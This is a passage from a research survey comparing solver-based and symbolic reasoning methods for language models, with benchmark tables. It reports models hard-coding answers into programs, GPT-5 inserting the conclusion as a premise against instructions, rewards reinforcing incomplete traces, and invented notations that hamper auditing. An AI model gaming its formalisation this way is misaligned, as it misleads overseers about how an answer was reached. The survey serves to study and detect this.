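Three systems from 2023 established this approach. Logic-LM, by Pan and colleagues, translates each problem for a suitable solver and returns the solver's error messages to the model so it can correct its formulas. LINC, by Olausson and colleagues, sends first-order logic to a theorem prover and takes a majority vote over several translations of the same problem. In Faithful Chain-of-Thought, by Lyu and colleagues, the model writes a chain of prose and code, and a program runs the code to get the answer.

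Translating a problem into logic for a solver helps transparency because the solver derives the answer from the formal text. Anyone can rerun the solver, change a premise and see whether the answer changes.

The guarantee holds only if the solver's result is the final answer. In *LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model writes a logic program and a reasoning engine runs it, but the model then reads the results along with other material and gives the verdict itself, which could contradict the engine's result. The system also discards any lines that don't compile, so the program that runs may lack an important rule.

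Even when the solver does have the last word, the model may have settled on an answer before it wrote the formulas.

### Where a solver still improves accuracy

The early systems also improved accuracy. With GPT-4, Logic-LM scored about 12 points higher than chain-of-thought reasoning on two logic benchmarks. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, repeated the comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek's reasoning model and GPT-5. Averaged over three benchmarks, using a solver raised no model's score by as much as one point, and two of the four models scored slightly higher when reasoning in prose.

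However, these benchmarks left little room for improvement, since reasoning in prose scored at least 96.4% in every test. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke also allowed only one attempt per problem, whereas Logic-LM let the model repair its formulas. The smaller gain is therefore not entirely due to better reasoning in prose.

The harder problems were generated puzzles that need up to 17 steps of inference. Up to 5 steps, chain of thought in prose and the solver method were almost equally accurate, both above 90%. The solver method led by 5 points at 6 to 9 steps, 8 points at 10 to 13, and 14 points at 14 to 17. At the greatest depth, it kept 76.7% of the accuracy it had on problems of one or two steps, while chain of thought kept 62.2%.

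On puzzles of 6 to 9 steps, adding rules and facts that led to irrelevant conclusions also lowered accuracy more when the model reasoned in prose (from 83.0% to 77.0%) than when it used a solver (from 86.7% to 83.7%).

The solver method is still less accurate on deeper problems because they have more statements to translate. Suppose a model translates each statement correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others. It would then translate every statement correctly in 89% of problems with 6 statements, but in only 72% of problems with 16. In the experiment, the translations of deeper problems more often used predicates inconsistently or applied rules to the wrong arguments. Errors in the prose reasoning were mostly faulty inferences or misread premises.

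The way Wang, Seggoju and Paschke built the puzzles may have affected the gap in both directions. They generated the logic first and then had it turned into simple English, which is probably easier to translate back into logic than text people wrote for other purposes. But they also discarded puzzles on which a language model's direct answer disagreed with the solver's, which may have removed some that are especially hard in prose.

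The study also found that translation doesn't require the largest models. With a solver, open models of 14 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families came close to GPT-5 on the benchmarks. Models with 1 to 4 billion parameters often wrote formulas that the solver couldn't read. The small versions of DeepSeek-R1 failed almost completely, because they kept trying to solve the problems in prose instead of translating them into logic as instructed.

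### Prose, Python and two solver notations

Pure deduction suits a solver well. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?*, tested a much wider range of 66 tasks, from sorting words to recognising sarcasm. The models answered in prose or wrote one of three kinds of program:

- ordinary Python, in which the model has to write the method of solution as well as the facts;
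- code for Z3, a solver that handles logic and arithmetic;
- a constraint notation, which lists variables, their possible values and the rules they must satisfy.

If a program failed to run, the model had up to three rounds to fix it. The table gives accuracy in percent and, in brackets, the share of programs that ran. The last two columns are for Qwen2.5-7B after the further training described below.

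| Notation | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B, general training data | Qwen2.5-7B, formal data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 66.7 | 63.4 | 52.3 | 49.7 | 52.7 |
| Python | 64.0 (91.5) | 54.0 (85.1) | 37.0 (78.6) | 40.0 (75.4) | 44.0 (83.5) |
| Z3 | 54.5 (87.4) | 42.5 (79.6) | 33.0 (70.0) | 27.1 (68.2) | 34.8 (76.5) |
| Constraint notation | 53.0 (84.0) | 43.0 (75.2) | 25.0 (52.1) | 20.0 (52.2) | 37.0 (68.1) |

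Jiang and colleagues report that accuracy was highest in prose, then fell with Python, Z3 and the constraint notation, in that order, for every model except QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that did well in all four. Their table also shows Qwen2.5-72B as a slight exception between Z3 and the constraint notation.

Programs that fail to run explain part of the decline. If these count as wrong answers, dividing accuracy by the share of programs that ran gives the accuracy of those that ran. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this is 47% or 48% in all three notations, so the notations differed almost entirely in how often the model's programs ran. For GPT-4o it is 70% in Python but only 62% in Z3 and 63% in the constraint notation, although the programs that ran may have covered different problems in each notation.

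The best notation also depended on the task. GPT-4o did best with prose on humour, linguistic style and several tasks that involve guessing a rule or an explanation. Python suited sorting, matching brackets and tracking objects as they change hands, because a program can store the current state in variables. Z3 did well on formal fallacies and other strict logic. The constraint notation did well on law school admission test questions, which consist mostly of constraints.

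Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o write several solutions to each training problem, kept those that ran and gave the correct answer, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on them. Compared with training on general data alone, accuracy rose by 17 points in the constraint notation, 8 in Z3, 4 in Python and 3 in prose. The training problems came from the same datasets as the test problems, so the gains on unfamiliar tasks could be smaller. In a separate experiment, training on examples in the constraint notation alone raised accuracy in that notation by 28 points but lowered it in Python by 16.

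### The same logic with different nouns

A prover doesn't use the meanings of words, so implausible premises shouldn't mislead it. Bansal and colleagues tested this with 81 problems in which earlier researchers had replaced the main nouns with implausible ones without changing the logic. They compared LINC with chain of thought, taking a majority vote over ten attempts with each method.

| Model | Prose, original | Prose, altered | LINC, original | LINC, altered |
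|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 87.7% | 61.7% | 60.5% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 72.8% | 60.5% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.6% | 90.1% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.9% | 90.1% | 70.4% | 74.1% |

Altering the problems never changed LINC's accuracy significantly, but when the models reasoned in prose, Mistral lost 26 points and Llama almost 20. Reasoning in prose was still more accurate than LINC for every model, even on the altered problems. LINC's steadiness would matter more to a developer who needs predictable behaviour than to one who wants the most correct answers.

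Much of LINC's loss came from answering "uncertain" when the premises settled the question, often because the formulas lacked a link such as that between "CuteDog" and "Dog". Bansal and colleagues therefore tried a combined method, NSCoT, in which the model writes a short prose explanation before each formula. On the 204 validation problems of the FOLIO benchmark, NSCoT was 1 to 10 points more accurate than LINC but still 2 to 14 points less accurate than chain of thought. On the smaller set of 81 problems, it didn't consistently improve on LINC.

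Returning the prover's error messages to the model allowed more formulas to run, but accuracy fell because the repaired formulas more often had the wrong meaning.

### Guaranteeing valid syntax

Constrained decoding can prevent many syntax errors without repair. It also seems less risky here than in the format experiments, because the grammar restricts only the translation and the solver does the reasoning. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Makes Large Language Models Better Logical Parsers* (Raspanti, Ozcelebi and Holenderski, 2025) tested it with 13 open models on FOLIO and on arithmetic word problems. The table shows results for five of the models, without and with the grammar, using five worked examples in the prompt.

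| Model | FOLIO, formulas that ran | FOLIO, correct | Arithmetic, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16% → 65% | 6% → 24% | 18% → 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% → 78% | 27% → 36% | 28% → 35% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 65% → 62% | 36% → 26% | 56% → 36% |
| Mistral 22B | 69% → 86% | 40% → 47% | 42% → 39% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 79% → 89% | 51% → 55% | 51% → 49% |

The grammar made far more of the small models' formulas run, but many of those formulas were wrong. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share that ran rose by 35 points and the share of correct answers by only 9. Guessing among FOLIO's three answers would be right about a third of the time, so the additional formulas seem to have been of little use. Some formulas still failed to run because this type of grammar can't require a predicate to have the same number of arguments throughout a problem.

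The grammar reduced accuracy for some larger models, most clearly Qwen2.5 14B, which lost 10 points on logic and 20 on arithmetic. The 22B and 27B models lost a little on arithmetic but gained on logic, so size alone doesn't explain the reversal. Raspanti and colleagues suspect that the grammar distorts the output of models that can already write the notation. A 20-point loss would be surprising under the conditions of Nguyen and colleagues' no-harm proof. The grammar may have excluded expressions that the solver would have accepted, or prevented the model from writing out its working first.

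### Contracts, where much goes unsaid

Unlike most benchmark problems, contracts leave some premises unstated. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, studied whether clauses in confidentiality agreements entail a given statement, contradict it or do neither (neutral). They relabelled 400 examples according to strict logic, and 89 changed from entailed or contradicted to neutral. For instance, one clause allows information to be used only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. This doesn't strictly entail that the information may be used only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure.

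| Model | Direct answer | Translation and Z3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 74.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 42.1% |

Only Claude did better with the Z3 solver than when answering directly, even though the labels followed the solver's definition of entailment. With Z3, two of the models scored below 48%, the score from always choosing the most common label. Direct answers tended to treat neutral statements as entailed, as if the model had added an assumption. With Z3, most models more often treated entailed statements as neutral, because the formulas left out something the clause supported. Some of the Z3 code was also faulty.

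A lawyer might prefer the second kind of mistake, since a "neutral" label at least prompts someone to look for the missing assumption. But the right assumptions aren't always clear to people either. Two annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels and disagreed mainly about whether a statement was entailed or neutral.

### Programs that already contain the answer

A wrong translation is at least an attempt to state the problem. Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, found that models sometimes solve the problem in their reasoning text and then write a program that prints the result. This is the most serious objection to the claim that solver methods are transparent. Suppose someone needs the earliest free hour between 9:00 and 17:00, and 9:00 to 10:00 is taken. A program that solves the problem might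 be:

```
busy = [(9, 10)]
for start in range(9, 17):
    if all(start + 1 <= a or start >= b for a, b in busy):
        print(start, "to", start + 1)
        break
```

A hard-coded program needs one line:

```
print("10 to 11")
```

Both programs print the same answer, and in each case it follows from the program by construction. But the second program contains neither the busy hour nor a search, so a reader learns no more from it about why 10:00 is right than from the answer alone. The reasoning that produced the answer is in the prose.

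Amonkar and colleagues classified 160 reasoning texts by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on logic puzzles and calendar, trip and meeting planning. Fewer than 75% of Qwen3's texts and fewer than 50% of DeepSeek-R1's were mainly about writing code. In the rest, the model tried to solve the problem itself. In some of those cases it worked out a solution but still wrote a program with real constraints and a search, so the figures don't measure how often the models hard-coded an answer.

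The prompts may have encouraged this behaviour. They kept the planning tasks' original wording, which asks for a finished schedule, and added an instruction to write a program. A model that found the schedule first was therefore following part of the request. A prompt that asked only for the constraints might have produced fewer hard-coded answers, but the experiment didn't test one.

Writing programs didn't usually improve accuracy either. It did worse than solving the problem directly in 15 of the 24 combinations of six models and four tasks according to the paper's abstract, or 16 according to its detailed count. Accuracy also fell sharply as the number of constraints grew, whereas it declined more gently on Wang, Seggoju and Paschke's puzzles. Most of the mistakes the researchers examined were constraints with a wrong detail, such as a meeting time of 9:16 that should have been 9:18.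 The solver can't detect such a mistake, because the altered problem is also valid.

Hard-coded answers can also get into training data. Jiang and colleagues kept programs that ran and gave the correct answer, but a program that only prints the correct answer would pass both tests. A model trained on such examples could learn to write its conclusion in the notation without stating the problem.

### How to detect a disguised answer

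A simple test is to change a fact in the program and run it again. If the busy period becomes 9:00 to 12:00, the first program prints 12 to 13. The hard-coded program has no busy period to change, which is enough to reveal the problem. A less obvious hard-coded program might list the busy hours correctly but consider only 10:00 as a starting time. After the change, it would print nothing, although several hours are free. An auditor could also check that every constraint in the original text appears in the program, but that requires interpreting the text again.

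In logic, a model can hard-code an answer by adding the conclusion as a premise. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for this in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 problems. The models wrote their premises and proofs in Lean, a language whose checker accepts only valid proofs. In one test, the researchers asked for a proof that the conclusion is true and, separately, for a proof that it is false. If the original premises are consistent, faithful translations can't support both, so two successful proofs show that at least one translation is wrong.

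When a model wrote the translation and the proof together, the researchers found no systematic cheating. Even when they told the model which answer to prove and hinted that a literal translation might not be enough, it usually reported failure if the proof didn't work. A second model judged that 77% of the wrong proofs it reviewed used faithful translations.

The results changed when the researchers separated the two stages and told the model not to alter its translation while writing the proof. GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 runs, and in 59 of the 105 cases the researchers classified, the new premise was the conclusion itself. This happened more often after earlier proof attempts had failed. Comparing the premises before and after the proof stage reveals the additions, and a stricter system could refuse them.

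DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its premises at the proof stage, but it sometimes mistranslated them at the start. In one problem, the premises said where an event took place and where someone had won, and the conclusion required a further rule to connect the two. DeepSeek-R1 translated a premise so that it already stated the conclusion. The premises then stayed the same between stages and the proof was valid, so neither comparing the premises nor checking the proof could reveal the error. It was visible only in the model's prose reasoning, where the model wrote that this reading "would make the theorem trivial".

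## Reasoning in symbols without a solver

A solver can't detect a mistranslation or a missing fact, so several research groups have stopped using one. Instead, the model both writes the symbols and draws the inferences, with the original text still in its prompt.

Reasoning in symbols without a solver keeps the model's tolerance for loose language. Unlike a prover, a model can supply the missing fact that brass is a metal, or recognise that a "CuteDog" is a "Dog". It also avoids parser failures. The two most common translation errors that Bansal and colleagues found were predicates with the wrong number of arguments and unexpected symbols in the prover's input, and a model can keep reasoning despite both.

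In systems such as *Logic-LM* (2023), a solver guarantees that every inference from a correct translation is valid. A model that reasons in symbols without a solver offers no such guarantee, because it can write an invalid step in correct notation.

### Translate, plan, derive, verify

The best-known method of this kind is SymbCoT, which Xu, Fei and colleagues (2024) presented in *Faithful Logical Reasoning via Symbolic Chain-of-Thought*. It prompts a model in four stages to translate the problem into formulas, plan how to get from the premises to the question, derive an answer using the rules of logic, and check both the translation and the derivation. After the first stage, the model works from both the English and the formulas.

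One of the paper's examples concerns a golf tournament. There was a six-way tie on the leaderboard, and one person in the tie was from Belgium. Descampe is from Belgium and is on the leaderboard. Is Descampe in the tie? With an ordinary chain of thought, the model answered yes. With SymbCoT, it first wrote:

```
premise 1   ∃x ( Tie(x, sixWay) ∧ From(x, Belgium) )
premise 2   Leaderboard(Descampe, 1992DuMaurierClassic) ∧ From(Descampe, Belgium)
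question    Tie(Descampe, sixWay)
```

The symbol ∃x means "there is some x such that". A rule called existential instantiation lets a reasoner give this unknown person a new name, such as c, and conclude that c is in the tie and comes from Belgium. Another rule splits premise 2 into its two parts, which gives From(Descampe, Belgium). But nothing establishes that c is Descampe, so the model correctly answered "uncertain".

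The model's explanation was less exact than its notation. A premise that Descampe was the only Belgian on the leaderboard would be enough to support the conclusion, but according to the explanation, a premise must directly state that Descampe was in the tie. A prover given the premise about the only Belgian would still return "uncertain", because the formula for premise 1 omits that the tied players were on the leaderboard. A model could recover this fact from the English and answer correctly, but its answer would then no longer follow from the formulas.

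The table shows the percentage of questions that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered correctly. The problems in ProofWriter are generated puzzles with simple facts and rules, those in LogicalDeduction require working out the order of a set of objects, and those in AR-LSAT come from the law school admission test.

| Benchmark | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | SymbCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 98.8 | 83.2 | 99.6 |
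| ProofWriter | 68.1 | 79.7 | 82.5 |
| FOLIO | 70.6 | 78.9 | 83.3 |
| LogicalDeduction | 75.3 | 87.6 | 93.0 |
| AR-LSAT | 35.1 | 43.0 | 43.9 |

With GPT-3.5, SymbCoT averaged 64.2% on the first three benchmarks, compared with 58.1% for chain of thought and 60.7% for Logic-LM, although Logic-LM did better on FOLIO. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke found that newer models solve nearly all similar benchmark problems in prose, so these results are now mostly of historical interest.

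Xu and colleagues also report that SymbCoT "executes" 100% of its formulas, on average 17.7 points more than Logic-LM. But no program executes these formulas, so the figure shows only that the model always processes its own notation, not that the notation is correct.

The verifier offers only limited protection because it is the same kind of model checking its own work. It raised GPT-4's score on FOLIO from 76.5% to 83.3% but made no difference on ProofWriter. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026) argue in *VERICOT* that models can't reliably verify their own logic, and they translate each step of a chain of thought into first-order logic to check it.

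As evidence of transparency, Xu and colleagues sorted answers into three groups: wrong, correct without valid reasoning, and correct with valid reasoning, which they call "faithful". Checking the reasoning is better than only counting correct answers, but the model may write a valid derivation without using it to reach its answer.

### Formalising only the relevant parts

Problems that are mostly ordinary language are awkward to translate completely into symbols. In *Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Quasi-Symbolic Abstractions*, Ranaldi, Valentino and colleagues (2025) propose a partial translation called QuaSAR. A single prompt has the model list the relevant quantities and relations (abstraction), restate the problem in a mixture of symbols and words (formalisation), solve it step by step (explanation), and give a short answer.

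In one example, fog takes 75 minutes to cover every 10 miles of a city that is 72 miles across, and the wind speed will halve in an hour. How long will the fog take to cover a quarter of the city? In shortened form, GPT-4o's response was:

```
abstraction     distance = 72 / 4 = 18 miles
                speed at first = 10 / 75 = 2/15 mile per minute
                speed after 60 minutes = 1/15 mile per minute
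formalisation   if the distance is more than the fog covers in 60 minutes,
                time = 60 + remaining distance / second speed
explanation     2/15 × 60 = 8 miles, so 10 miles remain
                10 / (1/15) = 150 minutes
                60 + 150 = 210 minutes
answer          210
```

The third line assumes that the fog slows down in proportion to the wind, which the problem doesn't state. Such an assumption can easily go unnoticed in prose, but here a reader can find it and question it.

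The paper contrasts this with a chain-of-thought answer of 150 minutes. That response ignores the change in the wind and says this is because the model was "instructed to provide the wrong final answer". If the prompt did contain that instruction, the two answers don't fairly illustrate the two methods.

Another example is more damaging to the claim of transparency. GPT-4o was asked how much more likely one is to roll a number above 5 twice in a row on a twenty-sided die than to roll four even numbers in a row. Fifteen of the numbers are above 5, so the difference is (15/20)² − (10/20)⁴ = 0.5, or 50 percentage points. GPT-4o wrote 14/20 instead of 15/20. Its formula gives 42.75 points, yet the model answered 50. That answer is correct, but it doesn't follow from the formula. The model may have worked it out in some other way or remembered it. A reader who redid the calculation would catch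 the mismatch.

With GPT-4o, QuaSAR beat a short prompt to think step by step on all seven benchmarks, by 2.0 to 6.7 points. The paper's introduction gives an average gain of 8%, but the average in its results table is 3.8 points. The average gains for Llama-3-70B and Qwen2-72B were 6.0 and 4.1 points. Smaller models benefited much less. Qwen2-7B did worse with QuaSAR on six of the seven benchmarks, but its score on olympiad problems rose from 9.8% to 27.8%.

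QuaSAR also made answers more stable. When Ranaldi and colleagues shuffled the options in multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.8% with chain of thought and stayed at 90.3% with QuaSAR. On altered versions of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 4.7 points with chain of thought and 1.2 with QuaSAR. The second result is more convincing, since the chain-of-thought drop in the first was about 14 questions in a thousand.

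The paper's best evidence on whether the traces help a checker comes from a test in which models tried to correct wrong solutions. Llama-3-8B corrected 83% of GPT-4o's faulty chains of thought and 88% of its faulty QuaSAR traces. Llama-3-1B corrected 64% of its own faulty chains of thought and 74% of its own faulty QuaSAR traces. GPT-4o corrected 98% of its own errors in both formats.

In one case, GPT-4o had correctly formalised a relation as y = 3b − 6 but later substituted 3 × 15 − 4. When asked to correct the solution, it identified the discrepancy and got the right answer. When asked to correct the prose version, it made the answer worse. The formalisation had given it a reference for checking the later line. However, the two methods produced different errors, which may not have been equally hard to correct, and a model could also have solved a problem again without using the trace.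 The test did not involve human participants.

Ranaldi and colleagues also used GPT-4o's traces to train small models. They kept traces with correct final answers, then had another model check that each trace included the essential steps. A trace like the one about the die would pass the first check and might well pass the second.

### Numbered rules and a running list of facts

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2025), in *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*, use even fewer symbols. They leave every fact and rule in English but number them, and the prompt includes solved examples that show how to apply them. This is one of their cases, without the irrelevant rules and steps:

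```
Rule4     Erin is red.
Rule12    Big things are quiet.
Rule14    If something is red then it is big.
question  Erin is not quiet. True, false or unknown?
```

KB = {Erin is red}
F(KB(Erin is red), Rule14) => Erin is big
KB = {Erin is red, Erin is big}
F(KB(Erin is big), Rule12) => Erin is quiet
KB = {Erin is red, Erin is big, Erin is quiet}
Validate(Erin is not quiet, KB(Erin is quiet)) = False
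```

KB stands for "knowledge base", and F means "apply this rule to these facts". The knowledge base is an explicit state that only grows, because facts in these puzzles never stop being true. The model must still recognize when it has already derived a fact. When reasoning in prose, Qwen3-8B sometimes derived the same facts about a mouse repeatedly. In the prose version of this example, it invented a rule that rough things are not quiet.

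The table shows accuracy in percent with a prose chain of thought and then with the symbols.

| Model | ProofWriter | FOLIO | PrOntoQA | LogicalDeduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.8 → 68.7 | 56.9 → 55.9 | 74.0 → 89.0 | 58.0 → 59.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8 → 78.7 | 66.7 → 65.7 | 95.8 → 97.2 | 72.7 → 77.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 → 77.0 | 74.0 → 65.2 | 97.2 → 97.8 | 81.7 → 86.3 |
| GPT-4 | 67.4 → 77.1 | 67.7 → 74.5 | 91.0 → 100 | 73.3 → 86.3 |

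The gains on ProofWriter are large. For Qwen3-8B, they came mainly from questions whose correct answer is "uncertain", to which the model more often answered true or false when reasoning in prose. On FOLIO, all three open models did at least as well in prose as in symbols. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue explain that FOLIO's problems resemble real life, so a model reasoning in prose can draw on outside knowledge, such as the fact that the tennis player Djokovic is famous. The symbolic prompt keeps the model to the listed rules, which makes its reasoning easier to check but gives up some of the flexibility that was a reason for doing without a solver.

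The GPT-4 row is less reliable because its prose scores come from another paper. Xu and colleagues measured GPT-4's prose score on PrOntoQA at 98.8%, which would reduce the gain there from 9 points to about 1.

The notation doesn't prevent invalid steps. In one puzzle, Rule14 was "If someone is quiet then they are nice". From the fact that Erin is nice, the model wrote:

```
F(KB(Erin is nice), Rule14) => Erin is quiet
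```

The model applied the rule backwards and answered "false" instead of "uncertain". It made the same mistake in prose, where it also misquoted the rule as "If someone is nice then they are quiet". A reader of the prose would have to search the problem for the original rule. The symbolic trace gives the rule's number, so a reader can look it up directly, and a program could check whether every cited rule was applied in the right direction.

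Nguyen, Dang and Inoue didn't build such a program. They support their claims about transparency with a few examples of errors and a plot in which the model's internal representations of the symbols cluster separately from those of content words. The plot suggests that the model distinguishes "KB" from "mouse", but not that it uses the knowledge base to reach its answer. They acknowledge that they relied on accuracy and that faithfulness and interpretability would need human evaluation.

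### Better notation or better instructions?

All three methods change much more than the notation. SymbCoT breaks the work into stages and adds a check. QuaSAR tells the model to omit no details and to make sure its formalisation is correct. The prompt with numbered rules demonstrates a systematic search. A prose prompt could ask for all of this too. None of the three papers compares its method with such a prompt, as Fan did for JSON, so we can't tell how much the symbols contributed.

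The papers do report what happened when they removed parts of their methods. For SymbCoT with GPT-4, average accuracy over the five benchmarks was:

| Stages included | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.8% |
| Translation | 67.1% |
| Translation, planning and derivation | 77.5% |
| All four | 79.9% |

Translation alone seems to add 6 points, but most of that comes from PrOntoQA, where accuracy rose from 77.4% to 98.6%. An ordinary chain of thought scored just as high there. Translation alone made no difference on FOLIO. Planning and derivation contributed more, but the researchers didn't test them without the formulas.

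Removing both abstraction and formalisation from QuaSAR lowered GPT-4o's average score on five benchmarks by 3.2 points, about as much as QuaSAR's lead over chain of thought on the same five. This does not clearly show that the symbols account for the gain, because removing the final step, which only tells the model to state its answer briefly in a fixed phrase, lowered the score by 2.5 points. Removing formalisation alone lowered it slightly more than removing both, possibly because the later instructions refer back to the formalisation, so a prompt without it may be confusing.

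The prose baseline in the study with numbered rules may have been too weak. The models had to write their prose inside a JSON record, which Lee and colleagues found can lower accuracy in small open models. On ProofWriter, Qwen3-8B scored 57.8% with this chain of thought and 60.0% when it answered immediately. The running list of facts was also important in the same study, but a model could keep such a list in plain sentences. This result supports keeping an explicit state more than it supports any particular notation.

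### Notations that models devise for themselves

People designed the notations discussed so far, choosing symbols that other people could read. In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, Pei, Huang and Wang (2026) let models invent the notation and select for accuracy and brevity.

The researchers show a model some solved problems and ask it to design a symbolic language that uses as few tokens as possible without harming its reasoning. The model produces many candidate languages, each with its own symbols, grammar and rules of use. The researchers test these on new problems and select the short, correct solutions. The model then uses those to revise the languages, and the best languages carry over unchanged. After five generations, the model chooses one or more languages for each new question. For the story of the key, such a language might reduce the whole trace to `k:R>B|?B` (an invented example).

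The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, with the average number of tokens per problem in brackets.

| Benchmark | Prose | Invented languages |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.9% (243) | 91.2% (89) |
| MATH-500 | 87.2% (878) | 86.8% (257) |
| GPQA | 49.1% (1,085) | 47.7% (228) |
| AIME 2021–24 | 46.1% (4,234) | 43.7% (2,361) |

Accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly, but accuracy per token improved greatly. The token counts exclude the description of each language, which adds 500 to 2,000 tokens to the prompt, though a developer can store the processed description and reuse it.

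Pei and colleagues connect these savings to a lower bound on the length of a trace. Suppose a question has M possible answers, the initial uncertainty about the answer is H bits, and the model must be right with probability 1 − δ. The trace must then carry at least this much information about the answer:

```
I = H − h(δ) − δ log₂(M − 1)
```

Here h(δ) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability δ. If each token can carry at most κ bits, the trace needs at least I/κ tokens on average. For four equally likely answers and a target of 90%, I is about 1.37 bits, so the trace needs an average of at least 137 tokens at 0.01 bits per token, or 35 at 0.04 bits.

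Read literally, the bound has little to do with mathematics, because a mathematical question already determines its answer, and the difficulty is in computing it. But it does show that in this kind of optimisation a token counts only for what it contributes to the answer. Repeating the full list of facts after each step, or citing the number of a rule, may help a reader find a mistake, but the search will discard both unless they also help the model.

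A notation can therefore be highly structured and still be hard for people to use. Pei and colleagues note that a symbol survives because it supports reliable inference, whether or not it means anything to a human. Each language comes with a description, but a reader would have to learn several languages, and the researchers didn't test whether anyone could. A model was also less accurate with languages that another model had developed than with its own, especially if the model that developed them was weaker than the one using them.

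Pei and colleagues warn that such traces could make human auditing harder, and suggest having a smaller model write a readable explanation at the end. But an overseer would still need to read the original code to check whether the explanation was accurate.

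## Fine-tuning experiments that measure both accuracy and readability

A model that has rarely seen a notation may use it badly even with a carefully worded prompt, but further training can make the notation familiar. Jiang and colleagues trained a model on formal languages and checked whether its programs ran and gave correct answers. Three 2025 studies trained models on different kinds of reasoning trace and also assessed the traces themselves, using test programs, a language model as judge, or human raters.

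In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train a model on worked solutions, adjusting its weights to make each token of a solution more probable given the tokens before it. This training treats tokens in the reasoning trace and the answer the same way. In *reinforcement learning with checkable rewards*, the model writes several responses to each problem, and a program scores them, for example by comparing the final number with the known answer. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

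*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning can quickly make small reasoning models stop writing complete traces, even when they still answer correctly. A developer who measured only accuracy would miss this.

### A trace that looks like a program's log

Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained a model to write its reasoning in a notation that resembles the programming language Python. The model first outlines a program by naming some functions and describing what each one does, without writing the code inside them. It then writes a log of calls to those functions. The log below is an invented example for a medical score that gives one point for each of three signs of illness:

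```
Calling analyze_input(patient note, question)...
...returned [temperature above 38, heart rate above 90, breathing rate above 20]
Calling get_data(patient note, temperature)...
...returned 38.6
Calling evaluate_rule(temperature above 38, 38.6)...
...returned 1
Calling get_data(patient note, breathing rate)...
...returned 24
Calling evaluate_rule(breathing rate above 20, 24)...
...returned 1
Calling sum_rules(1, 1)...
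...returned 2
```

The model writes the results of these functions itself instead of executing them as code, so it can get them wrong. But each kind of task has a small vocabulary of step names, and each step shows its input and output.

The model skipped the rule about heart rate here. If the patient's heart rate was 84, the score of 2 is still correct, so a reward for correct answers will reinforce a trace that leaves out a step. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) states the general point in its title.

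Leng and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. They had Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 write traces in the notation for 23 varied reasoning tasks, two sets of mathematics problems, and a set of medical calculations called MedCalcV2. They fine-tuned the model on these traces, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics and medical problems, with one reward for correct answers and another for following the format. They trained a second copy the same way on traces in ordinary prose. The table shows accuracy in percent after each stage.

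| Test | Prose, fine-tuned | Structured, fine-tuned | Prose, after reinforcement | Structured, after reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical formulas | 52.4 | 63.3 | 75.9 | 83.6 |
| Medical rules | 27.4 | 38.9 | 38.4 | 43.2 |
| GSM8K | 74.4 | 76.6 | 90.5 | 90.9 |
| MATH500 | 44.6 | 45.4 | 77.0 | 75.2 |
| GPQA | 31.8 | 30.3 | 38.4 | 34.3 |
| Average of five other tests | 51.7 | 45.9 | 54.1 | 54.3 |
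| Average of all ten | 48.9 | 48.4 | 59.1 | 59.9 |

On average, the notation did not reduce accuracy. But the structured model's small lead comes entirely from the two medical calculation tasks. Without them, the structured model averages 59.0% and the prose model 59.5%. The four-point gap on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, amounts to about eight questions and could be due to chance.

Before reinforcement learning, the structured model averaged 43.3% on the six tests outside the training mix, and the prose model averaged 48.4%. Supervised fine-tuning had taught the structured model to use the notation on familiar tasks, but the model was worse at applying the notation elsewhere. Reinforcement learning closed most of the gap, although its training problems came only from mathematics and medical calculation.

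Two details of the procedure favoured the notation. For the mathematics and medical problems, the prose model learned from the datasets' own solutions, while the structured model learned from traces that Claude wrote. The researchers also chose the mathematics problems for reinforcement learning partly by how often the structured model solved them.

Stronger prose reasoning was also available for comparison. A model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's long prose traces scored 53.4% on AIME24, a set of competition problems, while Leng and colleagues' two models each scored about 12%. So the experiment shows that the notation can match short prose, but not whether it can match the long, exploratory prose of modern reasoning models.

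### Auditing the log

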